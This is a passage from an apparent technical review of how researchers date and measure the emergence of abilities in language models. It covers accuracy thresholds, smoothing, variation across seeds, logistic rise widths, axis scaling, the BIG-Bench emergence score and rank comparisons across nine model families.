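Smoothing reduces noise by combining neighbouring scores. If the true accuracy is 40%, the average of three independent 20-question scores reaches 50% about 7.5% of the time, compared with 24% for a single score. However, an average of the current and two previous checkpoints lags behind changes in the score. If the score jumps from 0% to 100%, the average goes to 33%, 67% and then 100%, so it crosses 50% one checkpoint after the jump. An average centred on each checkpoint avoids the delay but still makes the jump look more gradual, so the rise width is best measured on the original scores.

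A fitted curve uses all the scores, and its upper plateau is a better estimate of the maximum than the single highest score. An S-shaped fit like that of Chang and Bergen works only if the scores follow that shape. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) found that word-learning curves often pause partway, at about the surprisal of a model that predicts each word from its frequency alone. A single S-shaped curve fits this pause badly, so the study used a double one. The three-segment fit used by Aoyama and colleagues gave consistent dates across three seeds in each of six training set-ups.

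Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, warn that a threshold suits only curves that move more or less in one direction. Several of their measures of word knowledge did not move this way. They smoothed each curve with a moving average and counted a word as learned once its score settled close to the neighbouring scores.

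The result depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.15, the vast majority of curves settled. With smaller tolerances, as many as half failed to settle in models trained on the smallest dataset, though the resulting dates were highly correlated for most pairs of tolerances. This rule needs no maximum, but it doesn't distinguish a word the model has learned from one it has stopped learning, and it counts a curve that never leaves the chance level as settled from the start.

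### Different random seeds

A precise crossing time for one run may not hold for another. Howe's 30 small models differed only in their seed and acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If the checkpoints had been 1,000 steps apart, the 30 runs would have shared three crossing times. When Billa trained each model size with three seeds, crossing times on the harder tasks typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps. Some differences between model sizes in that study are no larger than these differences between seeds. For example, the 1.8-million-parameter model learned two-digit addition at step 3,100 and the 7.4-million-parameter model at step 3,900.

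Averaging several runs can be misleading if some learn the skill and others do not. Let q be the share of runs that learned it, s their average score and f the average score of the rest. The overall mean is

mean = q × s + (1 − q) × f

If successful runs score near 1 and failed runs near 0, the mean is roughly q. A mean of 50% then indicates that about half of the runs learned the skill, even if no individual model scores near 50%.

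Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. On the test sentences, a model that followed the correct rule would score 100%, and one that used the shortcut would score 0%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, so their mean did describe a typical model. Plotting the individual runs distinguishes these cases, which the mean alone can't do.

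For addition, with 200 seeds at each model size, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. They plotted the share of successful runs and the mean accuracy of those runs separately. Both rose gradually with model size, except between two and three layers, while the most common score jumped. The runs still formed clusters when scored on a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token in the answer.

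They also found clusters in a larger model, the 500-million-parameter language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer, then retrained it with 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, one group of runs scored near zero because it failed to answer in the right format, and the other scored 25% or more. The runs also formed separate clusters in MMLU loss but not in ordinary training loss, so the split seems to be specific to the skill. Retraining a partly reset model is only a rough substitute for training large models from scratch, which would have taken far more compute.

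Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds per size, which is enough to show that timing varies but not to measure success rates precisely. If five of ten runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 19% to 81%. All ten runs succeeded for repeated strings at the two largest sizes, but even that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

Runs that never learn the skill have no crossing time, and leaving them out makes the average crossing time too early. A median can include them by counting each as later than the end of training, as long as more than half of the runs succeed. Failed runs also lower a relative threshold applied to the averaged curve. If only six of ten runs ever learn the skill, the mean levels off at about 60%, and it reaches half of that maximum when the third run succeeds.

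### Billa's check of the threshold

Billa measured RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use. RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. In the study's main result, RankMe reached its low point on the hard tasks (addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic) before the model acquired the ability, defined as 50% accuracy for three checkpoints in a row. Billa tested whether this result depended on that definition.

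The check used thresholds from 30% to 70% and required 3, 5 or 10 passes in a row. Billa reports that the low point came before acquisition for every hard task under all of these rules. But with a lower threshold, some of the easy tasks (which include copying and sorting) counted as acquired before the low point, so RankMe no longer gave advance warning of them.

This makes it unlikely that the result for hard tasks comes from the choice of 50%. But the result is less surprising because Billa classed tasks as easy or hard by how early the models learned them. RankMe reached its low point early on every task, so it would come before abilities that arrived late. The paper is also inconsistent about the exact rate. A separate breakdown using the same 50% rule gives 89% for the models with 25 million and 85 million parameters, which would fit one exception among nine combinations of task and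 difficulty.

Changing the metric had a larger effect than changing the accuracy threshold. With a range threshold on log-probability, RankMe came first in the 85-million-parameter model on 0% of hard tasks at a quarter of the range, 22% at half, 78% at three quarters and 100% at nine tenths. At the lower fractions, the model could hardly do the tasks.

On the parity task, a persistence rule can mistake guessing for skill. Guessing gets 50% of answers right on average, so a model that guesses on 1,000 new questions at each checkpoint has about a 51% chance of scoring at least 50%. It would need about 13 checkpoints on average to pass three times in a row. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the rule would typically date the skill to the first of those three passes, around step 1,100. Billa's dates for parity range from 300 to 3,700 steps, with no clear trend by difficulty or model size, so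 some of them may reflect lucky guessing. With a threshold of 70%, a model that guesses would practically never pass.

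## Judging whether the rise was sudden

A single crossing time does not show how fast the score rose, even if it is measured without error. Suppose two models both reach half of their maximum score at step 60,000, but one takes 4,400 steps to go from 10% to 90% of its maximum and the other takes 44,000. A researcher needs crossing times for at least two levels to tell them apart, and the result then depends on which levels, horizontal axis and checkpoints or models the researcher used.

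### The width of a logistic rise

Many learning curves are roughly logistic. A logistic curve is a symmetrical S-shape that starts slowly, is steepest at its midpoint and then levels off. If M is the model's own maximum, t₀ the midpoint and r the growth rate, the score at step t is

a(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

To find the crossing time for a relative threshold αM, set a(t) equal to αM. The maximum cancels out, which leaves e^(−r(t − t₀)) = (1 − α)/α. Taking logarithms gives

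t = t₀ + (1/r) ln(α/(1 − α))

When α is 0.5, the logarithm is zero and the crossing time is t₀, whatever the growth rate. At any other fraction, the crossing time depends on both t₀ and the growth rate. The two models above have growth rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 per step. With a 90% threshold, the fast one crosses at about step 62,000 and the slow one at about step 82,000. With a 10% threshold, the slow one crosses first, at about step 38,000, and the fast one at about step 58,000. If these were two tasks in one model, the order in which they emerged would depend on the chosen fraction.

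Subtracting the crossing time at a low fraction ε from the one at 1 − ε removes t₀ and leaves the rise width:

rise width = (2/r) ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The same formula holds for a curve that starts at chance, if both levels are range thresholds. The width is 2.2/r from 25% to 75%, 4.4/r from 10% to 90%, and 9.2/r from 1% to 99%. Two published widths can therefore be compared only if they use the same levels, or if both curves are close enough to logistic to convert one width to the other's levels.

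### A model of learning with an exact solution

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived logistic learning curves from a simple model of how skills develop. Their skills are parity problems. Each input has a task label and a string of 32 bits. Each task has its own set of three bits, and the answer depends on whether those bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks are much more common than others. In their main example, the frequency of task k is proportional to k^(−1.6).

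They represent each skill as a function g_k, which gives the right answer (+1 or −1) on inputs for task k and zero on all other inputs. These functions form a basis, so the full set of right answers is their sum multiplied by a constant S. The skill strength R_k is a single number that measures how closely the model's output follows g_k, and it equals S when the model has learned skill k completely.

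The solvable model starts with the functions g_k built in and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. It multiplies g_k by two adjustable numbers, which stand for two layers of a network, and their product is R_k. Training changes each number in proportion to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small. If η is the learning rate and f_k the share of inputs that belong to task k, the strength grows at the rate

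dR_k/dt = 2η f_k R_k (S − R_k)

and the solution is a logistic curve:

R_k/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) e^(−2η f_k S t))

The growth rate r is 2η f_k S, so the model learns common skills earlier and faster. With only one adjustable number per skill, the strength would grow fastest at the start, with no initial wait.

Nam and colleagues define the emergent time as the time a skill takes to reach a fraction ε of its target, and the saturation time as the time from ε to 1 − ε, which is the rise width:

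emergent time = (1/r) ln((S/R_k(0) − 1)/(1/ε − 1))

saturation time = (2/r) ln(1/ε − 1)

The table applies these formulas to a skill that starts at 1/1,000 of its target and has a growth rate of 0.001 per step.

| ε | Wait before the rise | Length of the rise | Rise divided by wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,300 steps | 9,200 steps | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 steps | 5,900 steps | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 4,700 steps | 4,400 steps | 0.93 |
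| 0.25 | 5,800 steps | 2,200 steps | 0.38 |

With ε at 0.05, the rise lasts about one and a half times as long as the wait, so the skill seems to develop gradually. The row for ε = 0.25 describes the same curve, but there the rise takes just over a third as long as the wait and looks sudden. The ratio depends on the starting strength but not on the growth rate. If the skill starts at a millionth of its target, the ratio at ε = 0.05 falls from 1.5 to 0.54, because the wait is longer while the rise takes the same time.

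The choice of ε also affects whether a model seems to learn its skills one at a time. Nam and colleagues call learning stage-like if the model finishes each skill before the next one emerges:

saturation time of skill k < emergent time of skill k + 1 − emergent time of skill k

If all the skills start at the same strength, this means the ratio of rise to wait must be below ((k + 1)/k)^1.6 − 1. For five skills, the four limits are 2.03, 0.91, 0.58 and 0.43. At ε = 0.25, the ratio is 0.38, which is below all four limits, so learning is stage-like throughout. At ε = 0.05, the ratio is 1.5, which is below only the first limit, so the later skills overlap. Nam and colleagues use 0.05 in their illustration and state that the starting strength must be small enough. To meet all four limits at ε = 0.05, the starting strength would have to be less than about one seventeen-millionth of the target.

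To test the theory, the team adjusted one constant to fit a two-layer network that learned a single skill. They then used the formula to predict when each skill would emerge in a network learning five. The predicted times were close, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill. It spreads a skill over several neurons, each with its own S-shaped curve, and the slowest ones create a long tail. Reporting the crossing times at 10%, 50% and 90% shows this asymmetry, which a single rise width would hide, because going from 50% to 90% takes longer than going from 10% to 50%.

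The rise also changes shape when plotted against the amount of data or the size of the network instead of training time. In one version of the theory, a model needs 800 examples to reach full strength on a skill but only 600 to reach half strength. When network size is the limit, strength grows linearly as the network gains the four hidden units the skill needs.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

A change of scale on the horizontal axis can make the same scores look gradual or sudden. Take an invented learning curve, curve A, in which the score depends on the number of training tokens n:

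a = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(log₁₀ n − 10)))

This curve is logistic in log₁₀ n, with its midpoint at 10 billion tokens and a slope of 3. It reaches 10% at about 2 billion tokens and 90% at about 54 billion, so the rise takes a 29-fold increase in training tokens. On a logarithmic axis from 100 million to 1 trillion tokens, the rise fills more than a third of the plot's width. On a linear axis from zero to 1 trillion, it fills 5% and looks almost vertical. If the linear axis ends at 100 billion tokens, the rise fills about half of the width.

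Changing the axis also moves the steepest point. Curve A is steepest at 10 billion tokens on the logarithmic axis, where the score is 50%, but at 2.1 billion tokens on the linear axis, where the score is 12%. A rule that places emergence at the point of fastest gain would therefore give token counts almost five times apart.

The effect is reversed for the invented addition model from the first section. Its rise, from 50,000 to 80,000 steps, fills a quarter of a linear axis that ends at 120,000 steps, but only a tenth of a logarithmic axis that runs from 1,000 to 120,000. Logarithmic axes compress the later part of training, so they make late rises look steeper and early ones gentler.

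Some critics have argued that reported jumps in scaling curves come from the logarithmic axis. In response, Wei redrew one of the curves on a linear axis, and the jump between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models was still visible. He also argues that a logarithmic axis is reasonable because developers increase model size by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

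That is a good reason to use a logarithmic axis for scaling curves. But within one training run, the model processes tokens at a steady rate, so a linear axis shows how much time someone monitoring the run would have to react. If a run of 1 trillion tokens takes 50 days, curve A goes from 10% to 90% in 2.6 days.

### What checkpoints and averages can hide

A rise width is the difference between two crossing times, so it is affected by the uncertainty in both. The addition model passed 10% of its maximum between 40,000 and 50,000 steps and 90% between 70,000 and 80,000. Its estimated rise width of 30,000 steps could therefore be anything from 20,000 to 40,000.

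Some rises happen entirely between two checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. Probes that had to distinguish sentences differing in one morally or emotionally significant word went from chance accuracy to their plateau between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Probes for syntax, and for moral differences that depended on several words together, improved gradually. The paper's hypothesis is that a model can quickly learn features that depend on individual words, but needs longer to learn those that require combining information across a sentence.

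The contrast between the probes is informative, but we know only that the sudden rises took fewer than 1,000 steps. How sudden that is depends on when they occurred. Training doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a rise across that interval would not look especially sudden on a logarithmic axis.

Averaging can hide sudden changes too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens in a set of test texts while they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each token's loss:

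loss(t) = final loss + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(t − τ)))

Here Δ is the size of the drop, τ is its time and λ is how abrupt it is. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short period and levelled off, but the average loss over all tokens fell smoothly. The team could reproduce the slope of the average curve by giving every token a drop of the same shape and varying only the timing. The smoothness therefore came mostly from the spread of learning times.

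The same can happen with a test score. Suppose the model takes 2,000 steps to learn each question on a test, and the midpoints of these learning periods are spread evenly over 40,000 steps. The overall score then takes about 32,000 steps to go from 10% to 90%, although the model learned every question quickly. Averaging over random seeds can also make a sudden rise look gradual. A gradual curve for a whole task is therefore weak evidence that the model learned any particular part of it gradually.

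Wang and colleagues use the S-shaped curve as a simple summary of noisy data and don't claim that tokens follow it exactly. They found that early and late drops had similar shapes when measured in training steps, so late drops would look more abrupt on a logarithmic axis. In Nam and colleagues' solvable model, by contrast, a skill that takes three times as long to emerge also takes three times as long to rise, and all the skills have the same shape on a logarithmic axis. A researcher therefore can't assume that early rises show how long later ones will take.

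### Measures of suddenness

One way to measure suddenness is to divide the rise width by the position of the rise. Mathematicians do this for random graphs, which are networks of n points where each pair is linked with probability p. As p increases, a property such as having every point connected goes from unlikely to likely. *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms* (2013) describes the width of this change as the range of p over which the property's probability climbs from ε to 1 − ε, and its position as the p at which that probability is, for example, one half. The threshold is sharp if the width divided by the position tends to zero as n grows. According to *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024), this must hold for every ε, and otherwise the threshold is called coarse.

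This definition avoids the problem of choosing ε, but it applies to a series of ever larger graphs and can't classify a single curve. In the solvable model, the width from 10% to 90% is 0.64 times the midpoint when the skill starts at 1/1,000 of its target, and 0.32 times the midpoint when it starts at 1/1,000,000. The ratio tends to zero for every ε as the starting strength shrinks, so the rise would count as sharp in that limit, but the choice of ε still matters at realistic starting strengths.

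Another measure comes from research on grokking, in which a network gets nearly all its training examples right long before its low accuracy on new examples rises. Researchers first described this in 2022 in networks that learned small arithmetic problems.

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fitted S-shaped curves to the accuracy on training examples and on new examples. They compared the two with these measures:

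relative sharpness = steepest slope on new examples / steepest slope on training examples

relative grokking gap = midpoint on new examples / midpoint on training examples − 1

They also measured absolute sharpness, which is the steepest slope on new examples by itself. Both kinds of sharpness fell as the delay grew, meaning that accuracy rose more gradually. This happened in a simple linear model and in a two-layer network that learned parity problems with irrelevant bits added.

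This finding depends on using a linear time axis. Suppose accuracy on training examples is rising by 2 points per epoch (one pass through the training data) when it reaches its midpoint at epoch 100, and accuracy on new examples is rising by 0.5 points per epoch when it reaches its midpoint at epoch 1,000. The relative sharpness is 0.25, so the later rise is gentler. On a logarithmic axis, each slope is multiplied by its epoch, which gives 200 for training examples and 500 for new ones, so the later rise is two and a half times as steep. For large language models, the comparison is often impossible because they are trained on most of their text only once and don't first memorise it.

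The steepest slope on a logarithmic axis can also be a measure in its own right. Stephan (2026), in *Sharpness Characterizes Hill Functions*, uses it for the curves that biologists fit to responses to a dose x:

x^h / (K^h + x^h)

These Hill functions are logistic in log x. Curve A is one of them, with K at 10 billion tokens and h at about 1.3. A Hill function's steepest slope is h/4 per unit of ln x, which for curve A is about 75 percentage points per tenfold increase in training. Stephan proved that when h is a whole number, no curve in a broad class of response formulas of degree h can be steeper.

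This measure gives the same result whether the researcher counts tokens or billions of tokens, but it depends on where the count starts. If a developer restarted the count at step 40,000, the addition model's rise would run from 10,000 to 40,000 steps, a fourfold increase instead of a 1.6-fold one. The steepest slope is also sensitive to noise. If a model's true accuracy on a 100-question test stayed at 50%, its largest gain across 20 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints would typically be about 13 points.

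The table compares the addition model, over its run of 120,000 steps, with curve A over a run of 1 trillion tokens.

| Measure | Addition model | Curve A |
|---|---|---|
| Rise width as a share of the run | 25% | 5% |
| Rise width divided by midpoint | 0.43 | 5.2 |
| Increase in training from 10% to 90% of the maximum | 1.6-fold | 29-fold |
| Steepest gain per tenfold increase in training | 5.2 times the maximum | 0.75 times the maximum |

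Curve A's rise is more sudden than the addition model's as a share of the run, but less sudden on the other three measures. Anyone who claims that one ability emerged more suddenly than another therefore needs to say which measure they used.

### The BIG-Bench emergence score

The measures above need a learning curve with many checkpoints, whereas a scaling curve may have only a handful of models. BIG-Bench's emergence score, also called breakthroughness, is designed for such curves. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the scores of models in order of size, then

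emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the one with the lowest. If most changes between neighbouring models are small and one is very large, the large one has little effect on the median, so the emergence score is high. Zhao and colleagues used this score alongside a measure called linearity, which uses the mean instead of the median.

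The formula uses the order of the models but not their sizes, so the result depends heavily on which models the researcher tested. Curve A illustrates this if we treat it as a scaling curve of separate models, each trained on a different number of tokens.

| Models tested | Emergence score |
|---|---|
| Five models, with 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens | 3.1 |
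| The same five without the 10-billion-token model | 22 |
| The same five plus models with 1 million and 10 million tokens | 22 |
| Nine models from 100 million to 1 trillion tokens, each with about 3.2 times as many as the last | 10 |

Leaving out one model in the middle makes the emergence score seven times as high, and so does adding two small models that can't do the task. If most neighbouring models have identical task scores, such as zero on a short exact-match test, the median difference between neighbours is zero and the emergence score is infinite.

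Schaeffer and colleagues write that a high score only suggests emergence. They add that some curves could look emergent by chance, because BIG-Bench has 220 tasks, several metrics per task and several model families.

Wei accepts that a scaling curve might look smooth if researchers could test enough model sizes. He argues that emergence would still be notable, because scores stay flat up to some size and nobody could predict the later rise from the flat part. This argument is about predictability, which the emergence score doesn't measure. How fast scores rise doesn't determine whether the rise can be predicted.

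### Evidence from more than one curve

Researchers often describe a steep rise as a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a steep curve from a system of one size can't support this description, and that fitting an S-shaped curve to a single run is far from enough. Physicists check whether the change becomes sharper as the system grows, much as mathematicians do with random graphs.

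Bi and colleagues ran this check on small transformers that learned addition modulo a prime number p. (Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2.) A larger p gives the model more numbers to tell apart, so they treated p as the size of the system. For each prime, they trained models on different shares of the p² possible sums, with 50 random seeds per share. They measured how concentrated the models' internal representations were in a few main directions.

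This concentration rose as the training share increased. For larger primes p, the rise happened over a narrower range but stayed at a share of roughly 40%. The variation between seeds at the transition kept growing with p, which fitted a phase transition better than a simple model of gradual change.

This is fairly strong evidence of a real transition in that system, though the team tested only one simple alternative. The horizontal axis was the share of sums used for training, so the result doesn't show that any model improved suddenly during training. The check is also hard to repeat on a scaling curve. Bi and colleagues argue that changing a network's width, depth or number of parameters produces a different kind of system, not a larger version of the same one.

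*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) defines a capability as emergent if a task that needs it and other tasks improve nonlinearly at the same time. The model must also be learning some structure in the data that explains the improvement, such as the grammar of a language.

They tested this with an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words could go together. For example, a telephone could not walk. The model learned to produce grammatical sentences within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, just as its grammar reached its best level, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together. Soon afterwards, its performance also jumped on unscrambling sentences and on writing sentences with given words.

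The model learned more slowly which descriptions fitted which things. The team explained this with percolation, in which small clusters merge into a large one as random links are added. If the training text describes a man as tall and as walking, and a lawyer as walking, the model could infer that a lawyer can be tall. Each pair of words seen together is a link in such a chain. With E things and K properties, a large cluster forms once the text contains about 1/√(EK) of the possible pairs. For 100 things and 400 properties, that is 0.5%, or 200 of the 40,000 pairs. Under this theory, a language with more properties should need more training before the ability appears, and the team found that it did.

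Requiring nonlinear improvement is a weak criterion, because almost any curve is nonlinear on some axis. In the last phase of the experiment, performance rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which would curve on a linear one. Requiring tasks to improve together is more useful, because two scores that rise between the same two checkpoints do so on any axis. However, they might rise together only because both tests use the same answer format, which the model has just learned.

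The definition would also exclude the skills in Nam and colleagues' model, which emerge one at a time because they share no structure. Simultaneous improvement is therefore better evidence of a shared cause than of a fast rise, and a researcher who finds it still needs to report the rise width of each task.

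## Comparing models of different sizes

Suppose a small model levels off at 20% accuracy on a task and a large one at 95%. If a model counts as having acquired the skill when it reaches half of its own maximum accuracy, the threshold is 10% for the small model and 47.5% for the large one. The small model can therefore cross its threshold first, even though it never exceeds 20% accuracy. This happens in the invented learning curves below, where the large model is more accurate at every checkpoint.

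| Training tokens (billions) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 6% |
| 200 | 11% | 18% |
| 300 | 16% | 35% |
| 400 | 19% | 58% |
| 500 | 20% | 78% |
| 600 | 20% | 90% |
| 700 and 800 | 20% | 95% |

The small model passes its threshold at 200 billion tokens. The large model already scores 18% at that point but doesn't pass its own threshold until 400 billion.

### Whose maximum to use

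A researcher can set the threshold as a fraction of each model's own maximum, the largest model's maximum, or a perfect score. The table applies all three choices to the curves above, with fractions of one half and one fifth.

| Threshold | Small model: score required | Small model: crossing time | Large model: score required | Large model: crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of own maximum | 10% | 200 billion | 47.5% | 400 billion |
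| Half of the largest model's maximum | 47.5% | never | 47.5% | 400 billion |
| Half of a perfect score | 50% | never | 50% | 400 billion |
| One fifth of own maximum | 4% | 100 billion | 19% | 300 billion |
| One fifth of the largest model's maximum | 19% | 400 billion | 19% | 300 billion |
| One fifth of a perfect score | 20% | 500 billion | 20% | 300 billion |

The capability emerges first in the small model only if the threshold is set relative to each model's own maximum score. The other two choices require the same score from both models, so on any single task they work as fixed thresholds.

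Thresholds based on the best model's score and on a perfect score differ when there are several tasks. If the largest model reaches 95% on copying and 30% on multi-step arithmetic, half of its maximum is 47.5% on copying but only 15% on arithmetic. This low bar gives arithmetic an emergence date even if no model does it well. The dates also depend on which models are in the study. If a researcher adds a larger model that scores 80% on arithmetic, the bar rises from 15% to 40%, and every other model's date can change. Using a perfect score as the reference avoids both problems, but it gives no date for tasks that no model masters. The best model in the study is the more practical reference for a score like surprisal, where nobody knows the best possible value.

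The own maximum still has a use, because it separates timing from height. If a learning curve is logistic with maximum M, midpoint t₀ and growth rate r, it crosses a fixed threshold θ at

t = t₀ + (1/r) ln(θ/(M − θ))

provided that M is greater than θ. Take two models with a midpoint of 300 billion tokens and a growth rate of 0.01 per billion, one levelling off at 95% and the other at 60%. Both reach half of their own maximum at 300 billion tokens. They reach 50% accuracy at about 311 and 461 billion, and the whole difference comes from their final scores. The own maximum is therefore suitable for asking whether two models learn at the same pace, but not for asking which could do the task first.

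### Nine models under both rules

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026), Liu and colleagues applied fixed and relative thresholds to the same learning curves to test how much this choice matters. They wanted to know whether different models learn skills in the same order. They studied OLMo-2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo-3 (7 billion), Amber (7 billion), Crystal (7 billion) and Pythia (410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion). The models' training text varied widely. For example, Crystal's contained much more code, while Amber's was mostly ordinary language.

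The learning curves cover the first trillion tokens of training, except for Pythia's, which end at 300 billion. Twenty checkpoints at the stated spacing of 20 billion tokens would cover only 400 billion, so the longer runs must have had wider gaps or more checkpoints.

The suite consists of 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", and a composite one to turn "run" into "RUNNING". Each test has between 5 and 1,000 questions. Liu and colleagues expected composite tasks to emerge no earlier than their parts, and this held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The example of that simple task uses a whole sentence, so it may be harder than finding the first letter of a single word, as the composites require.

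To compare two models, the paper ranks the tasks by crossing time in each model and calculates the rank correlation. An appendix gives the results for all 36 pairs of the nine models.

| Rule | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 50% accuracy | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| Fixed, 80% accuracy for three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| Relative, 50% of own maximum | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
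| Relative, 80% of own maximum | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

The main text reports an average of 0.81 over 45 pairs, because it adds a tenth model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, and uses a fixed threshold of 80%. The number of tasks also varies, from 91 in the main text to between 93 and 107 for each pair in the appendix.

With relative thresholds, agreement collapsed for some pairs and hardly changed for others.

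| Pair | Fixed, 50% | Relative, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 410M | 0.910 | 0.866 |
| Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 12B | 0.909 | 0.828 |
| Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 1B | 0.907 | 0.492 |
| Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B | 0.716 | 0.085 |
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 13B | 0.865 | 0.563 |

A correlation of 0.085 on 97 tasks is indistinguishable from chance. A researcher with only the relative dates for that pair would conclude that the two models learned the tasks in unrelated orders.

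Liu and colleagues also ran an analysis that doesn't depend on thresholds. They predicted a composite task's whole learning curve from the curves of other tasks that the same model represented similarly. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. This is good evidence that learning has a structure within each model, but it doesn't show that different models learn tasks in the same order.

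### Do unequal maxima explain the drop?

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds fail because they depend on each model's maximum. They write that a weak model may reach its threshold early without real competence, while a stronger one may never reach it. The claim about weak models is plausible, and this is what happens in the invented example above. The claim about stronger models can't be right for the rule as they define it, because a model's best checkpoint always reaches any fraction of its own maximum. A stronger model can only reach its threshold late.

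If unequal maxima caused the drop, agreement should drop least between models with similar abilities. Size alone is a poor guide to agreement. Pythia 1.4B agrees much better with another Pythia model almost nine times its size than with OLMo-2 1B, which is slightly smaller. The published correlations fit better if Amber is grouped with the three Pythia models and Crystal with the four OLMo models. The table gives the averages for these groups.

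| Pairs | Number | Fixed, 50% | Relative, 50% | Fixed, 80% | Relative, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from Pythia and Amber | 6 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Both from OLMo and Crystal | 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| One from each group | 20 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

At the 50% level, agreement drops most between the groups. Unequal maxima would produce this pattern if Amber, like Pythia, levels off at low scores on many tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the grouping comes from the correlations themselves and Amber no longer fits clearly with Pythia at 80%. Agreement also falls from 0.90 to 0.63 among the OLMo models and Crystal, so a divide between weak and strong models can't fully explain the drop.

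### Tasks that a model never learns

The two rules also treat never-learned tasks differently, which alone could produce much of the gap. Under the fixed rule, Liu and colleagues rank every task a model never learned as tied for last. If two models fail the same tasks, those tasks count as agreement about learning order, even though neither model learned them.

This effect can be large. Suppose that a share u of the tasks comes last in both models, and that the models learn the remaining tasks in completely unrelated orders. With many tasks, the expected rank correlation is

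3u / (3u + (1 − u)²)

| Share of tasks that neither model learns | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.65 |
| 40% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.86 |

Twelve of the composite tasks require spelling a whole word backwards, and according to the paper, scores on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. If neither model in a pair learned any of the twelve, these tasks alone would give a correlation of about 0.34.

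Agreement about which tasks are too hard is a real finding, but it differs from agreement about the order of learning. The published results offer weak evidence that shared last places aren't the main source of agreement. The stricter fixed rule should leave more tasks in last place, yet its average correlation is lower (0.790 instead of 0.860). However, the stricter rule may also create more tasks that only one model learns, which could itself lower the correlation.

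Relative thresholds can spread the same tasks across the ranking. If a model never gets more than one question in 20 right, half of its maximum is 2.5%, so the first lucky answer determines when the capability counts as having emerged. If it never gets any right, its maximum is zero, and its first checkpoint meets the threshold. Unless the researchers' code handles this case separately, a task that a weak model never learns would come first in that model's ranking. The same task would come near the end for a strong model that learned it late, whereas the fixed rule would put it near the end for both models.

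On a true-or-false task, even half of a perfect score is no better than chance, so the relative date may only show when the model began to answer in the right format. The paper states that its fixed thresholds are above chance on every task, but on true-or-false tasks only the 80% threshold is, because the 50% threshold equals chance.

All of this is inference from the paper's rules and tables; Liu and colleagues do not report it. A researcher could test it by reanalyzing their learning curves, keeping only the tasks on which both models in a pair reached 50% and recalculating the correlations under both rules. If fixed thresholds still gave a correlation near 0.8, the models would share a real order of learning. If relative thresholds gave a much lower correlation on the same tasks, the models' unequal maxima would explain the difference. If the gap between the rules nearly disappeared,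 most of it would have come from tasks that at least one model never learned. Comparing the rules on the same tasks matters because removing the hardest tasks can by itself lower a correlation.

Wang (2026) argues in *Coupled Scaling* that a valid comparison of learning systems must specify how data, compute, training time and other resources change along the chosen axis. The nine training runs differ in length, so the reanalysis should cut every run at 300 billion tokens, where the Pythia runs end. Otherwise, a model with a longer run has more time to raise its maximum and to leave last place.

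### Using pretraining loss as the common axis

Models of different sizes also learn different amounts from the same number of tokens. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted task scores against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. All the models had the same design, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and mixture of English and Chinese training text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each on 12 sets of questions.

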